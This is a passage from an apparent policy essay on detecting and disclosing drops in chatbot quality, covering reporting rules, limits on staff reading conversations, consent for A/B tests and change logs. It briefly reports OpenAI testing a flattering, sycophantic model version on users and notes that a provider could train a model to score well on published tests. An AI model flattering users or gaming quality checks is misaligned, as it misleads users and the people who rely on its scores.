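| EU Article 72 | Performance and compliance of high-risk systems | The provider, with documentation for authorities |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks of the most advanced models | The AI Office |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Performance and harmful effects of high-impact uses | The agency; the public sees an inventory |
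| US medical-device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | The FDA, which publishes many reports |

None of these rules requires a company to publish how good an ordinary chatbot's answers are, or to report that they have become worse.

### Conversations that engineers can't read

Even a provider's own staff may be unable to see a fault. Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, particularly those not sent in as feedback. So when complaints grew in August 2025, engineers couldn't simply open the conversations that had gone wrong.

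This can leave engineers with very few conversations to examine. Suppose 8,000 of a million requests (0.8%) go to the wrong servers. If one in ten of those gets a visibly worse answer, and one in a hundred of the people affected reports it, engineers can read eight conversations, mixed in with reports about everything else.

The restriction is still worth having because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names may not be enough to protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of someone's activity could identify them.

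A provider can learn a lot without reading conversations by recording which server and software version produced each answer. If users give a thumbs-down to 2% of answers from most servers but 4% from one group, engineers can start by checking that group. OpenAI's Codex team similarly made complaints traceable to particular hardware. If a fault can be found only by reading the text, the provider can ask the person who complained for permission to read that conversation. Anthropic encourages people to send such reports and says that the tools it has promised for investigating them will not weaken privacy.

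### Should users consent to experiments?

Providers seldom ask people before including them in an A/B test. The practice drew wide criticism in 2014, when Facebook researchers published an experiment that had altered the emotional content of almost 700,000 people's news feeds for a week without telling them. US rules on human research mainly cover work that the federal government funds or conducts, so they usually don't apply to a company testing its own product.

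Defenders of unannounced tests point out that a company can release a new version to everyone without asking for consent. Giving it to a tenth of users before everyone else exposes fewer people to a bad version, and the control group makes harm easier to detect. If companies needed consent to test a change but not to release it, they would have a reason to skip the test. Asking for consent could also distort the results, because people who know they have a new version may judge it differently.

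Critics reply that people accept updates assuming the company believes they are improvements. Some experiments violate that assumption. Bing, for example, deliberately gave people worse search results. A chatbot test may also reach someone in a crisis. OpenAI gave its flattering HH version to users in an A/B test without first testing it for sycophancy. Few people read the terms of service that supposedly record their agreement.

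EU law matches the critics' position in one area. The AI Act generally requires informed consent for real-world tests of high-risk systems that are not yet on the market, and the 2026 amendment extended such testing to AI in regulated products. This rule does not cover routine A/B tests of a released chatbot.

The defenders' argument is convincing when the company would willingly give either version to everyone. It doesn't justify testing a version the company expects to be worse, or withholding a safeguard known to work, and tests of either kind should require specific consent. For ordinary tests, a provider could say publicly that it runs them and let people opt out. This needn't bias the comparison if the provider removes those people before assigning anyone to a group, though the results would then apply only to the people who stayed in.

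### Should providers announce every change?

Businesses that build on a model have the clearest reason to want announcements. As Chishti and colleagues point out, a business whose tests suddenly fail can't tell whether the cause is new weights, a new safety policy, a server change or chance. Disclosure would also let outsiders check companies' claims about themselves. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. That may well be true, but customers can't verify it. Anthropic said it shared more detail about the 2025 faults than it usually does.

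Providers have reasonable objections to disclosing changes to their systems. They make changes constantly, and a full list would make the few that matter hard to find. Details could reveal trade secrets or help someone get around a safety filter. People who hear that a model has changed may also imagine differences, which would make their complaints less useful.

A dated log of all changes, with sensitive details left out, would be a better compromise than announcing only the changes that a provider expects to affect answers. Such announcements would have covered Claude Code's lower reasoning effort and its length limit in 2026, but not the caching bug or the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025, because Anthropic expected both changes to be harmless. With a full log, a business could check whether its failures began on the day of a server change without knowing exactly what the change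 was.

EU consumer law already requires a company, in general, to give advance notice of a change that makes a digital service more than slightly worse for a consumer, though the company can do this only if it knows about the loss. It generally also has to let the consumer end the contract, unless it lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

Publishing quality scores raises other problems. A provider could choose tests that flatter its model, or train the model to do well on them. Daily scores would also move by chance, and each dip would prompt new complaints. An outside body could reduce these problems by choosing the questions, keeping them secret and publishing weekly averages with margins of error. Such scores would have missed Anthropic's routing error in its early weeks, when it affected fewer than one request in a hundred. They would be more useful for checking broad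 claims, such as the claim that Gemini had become worse for most users.
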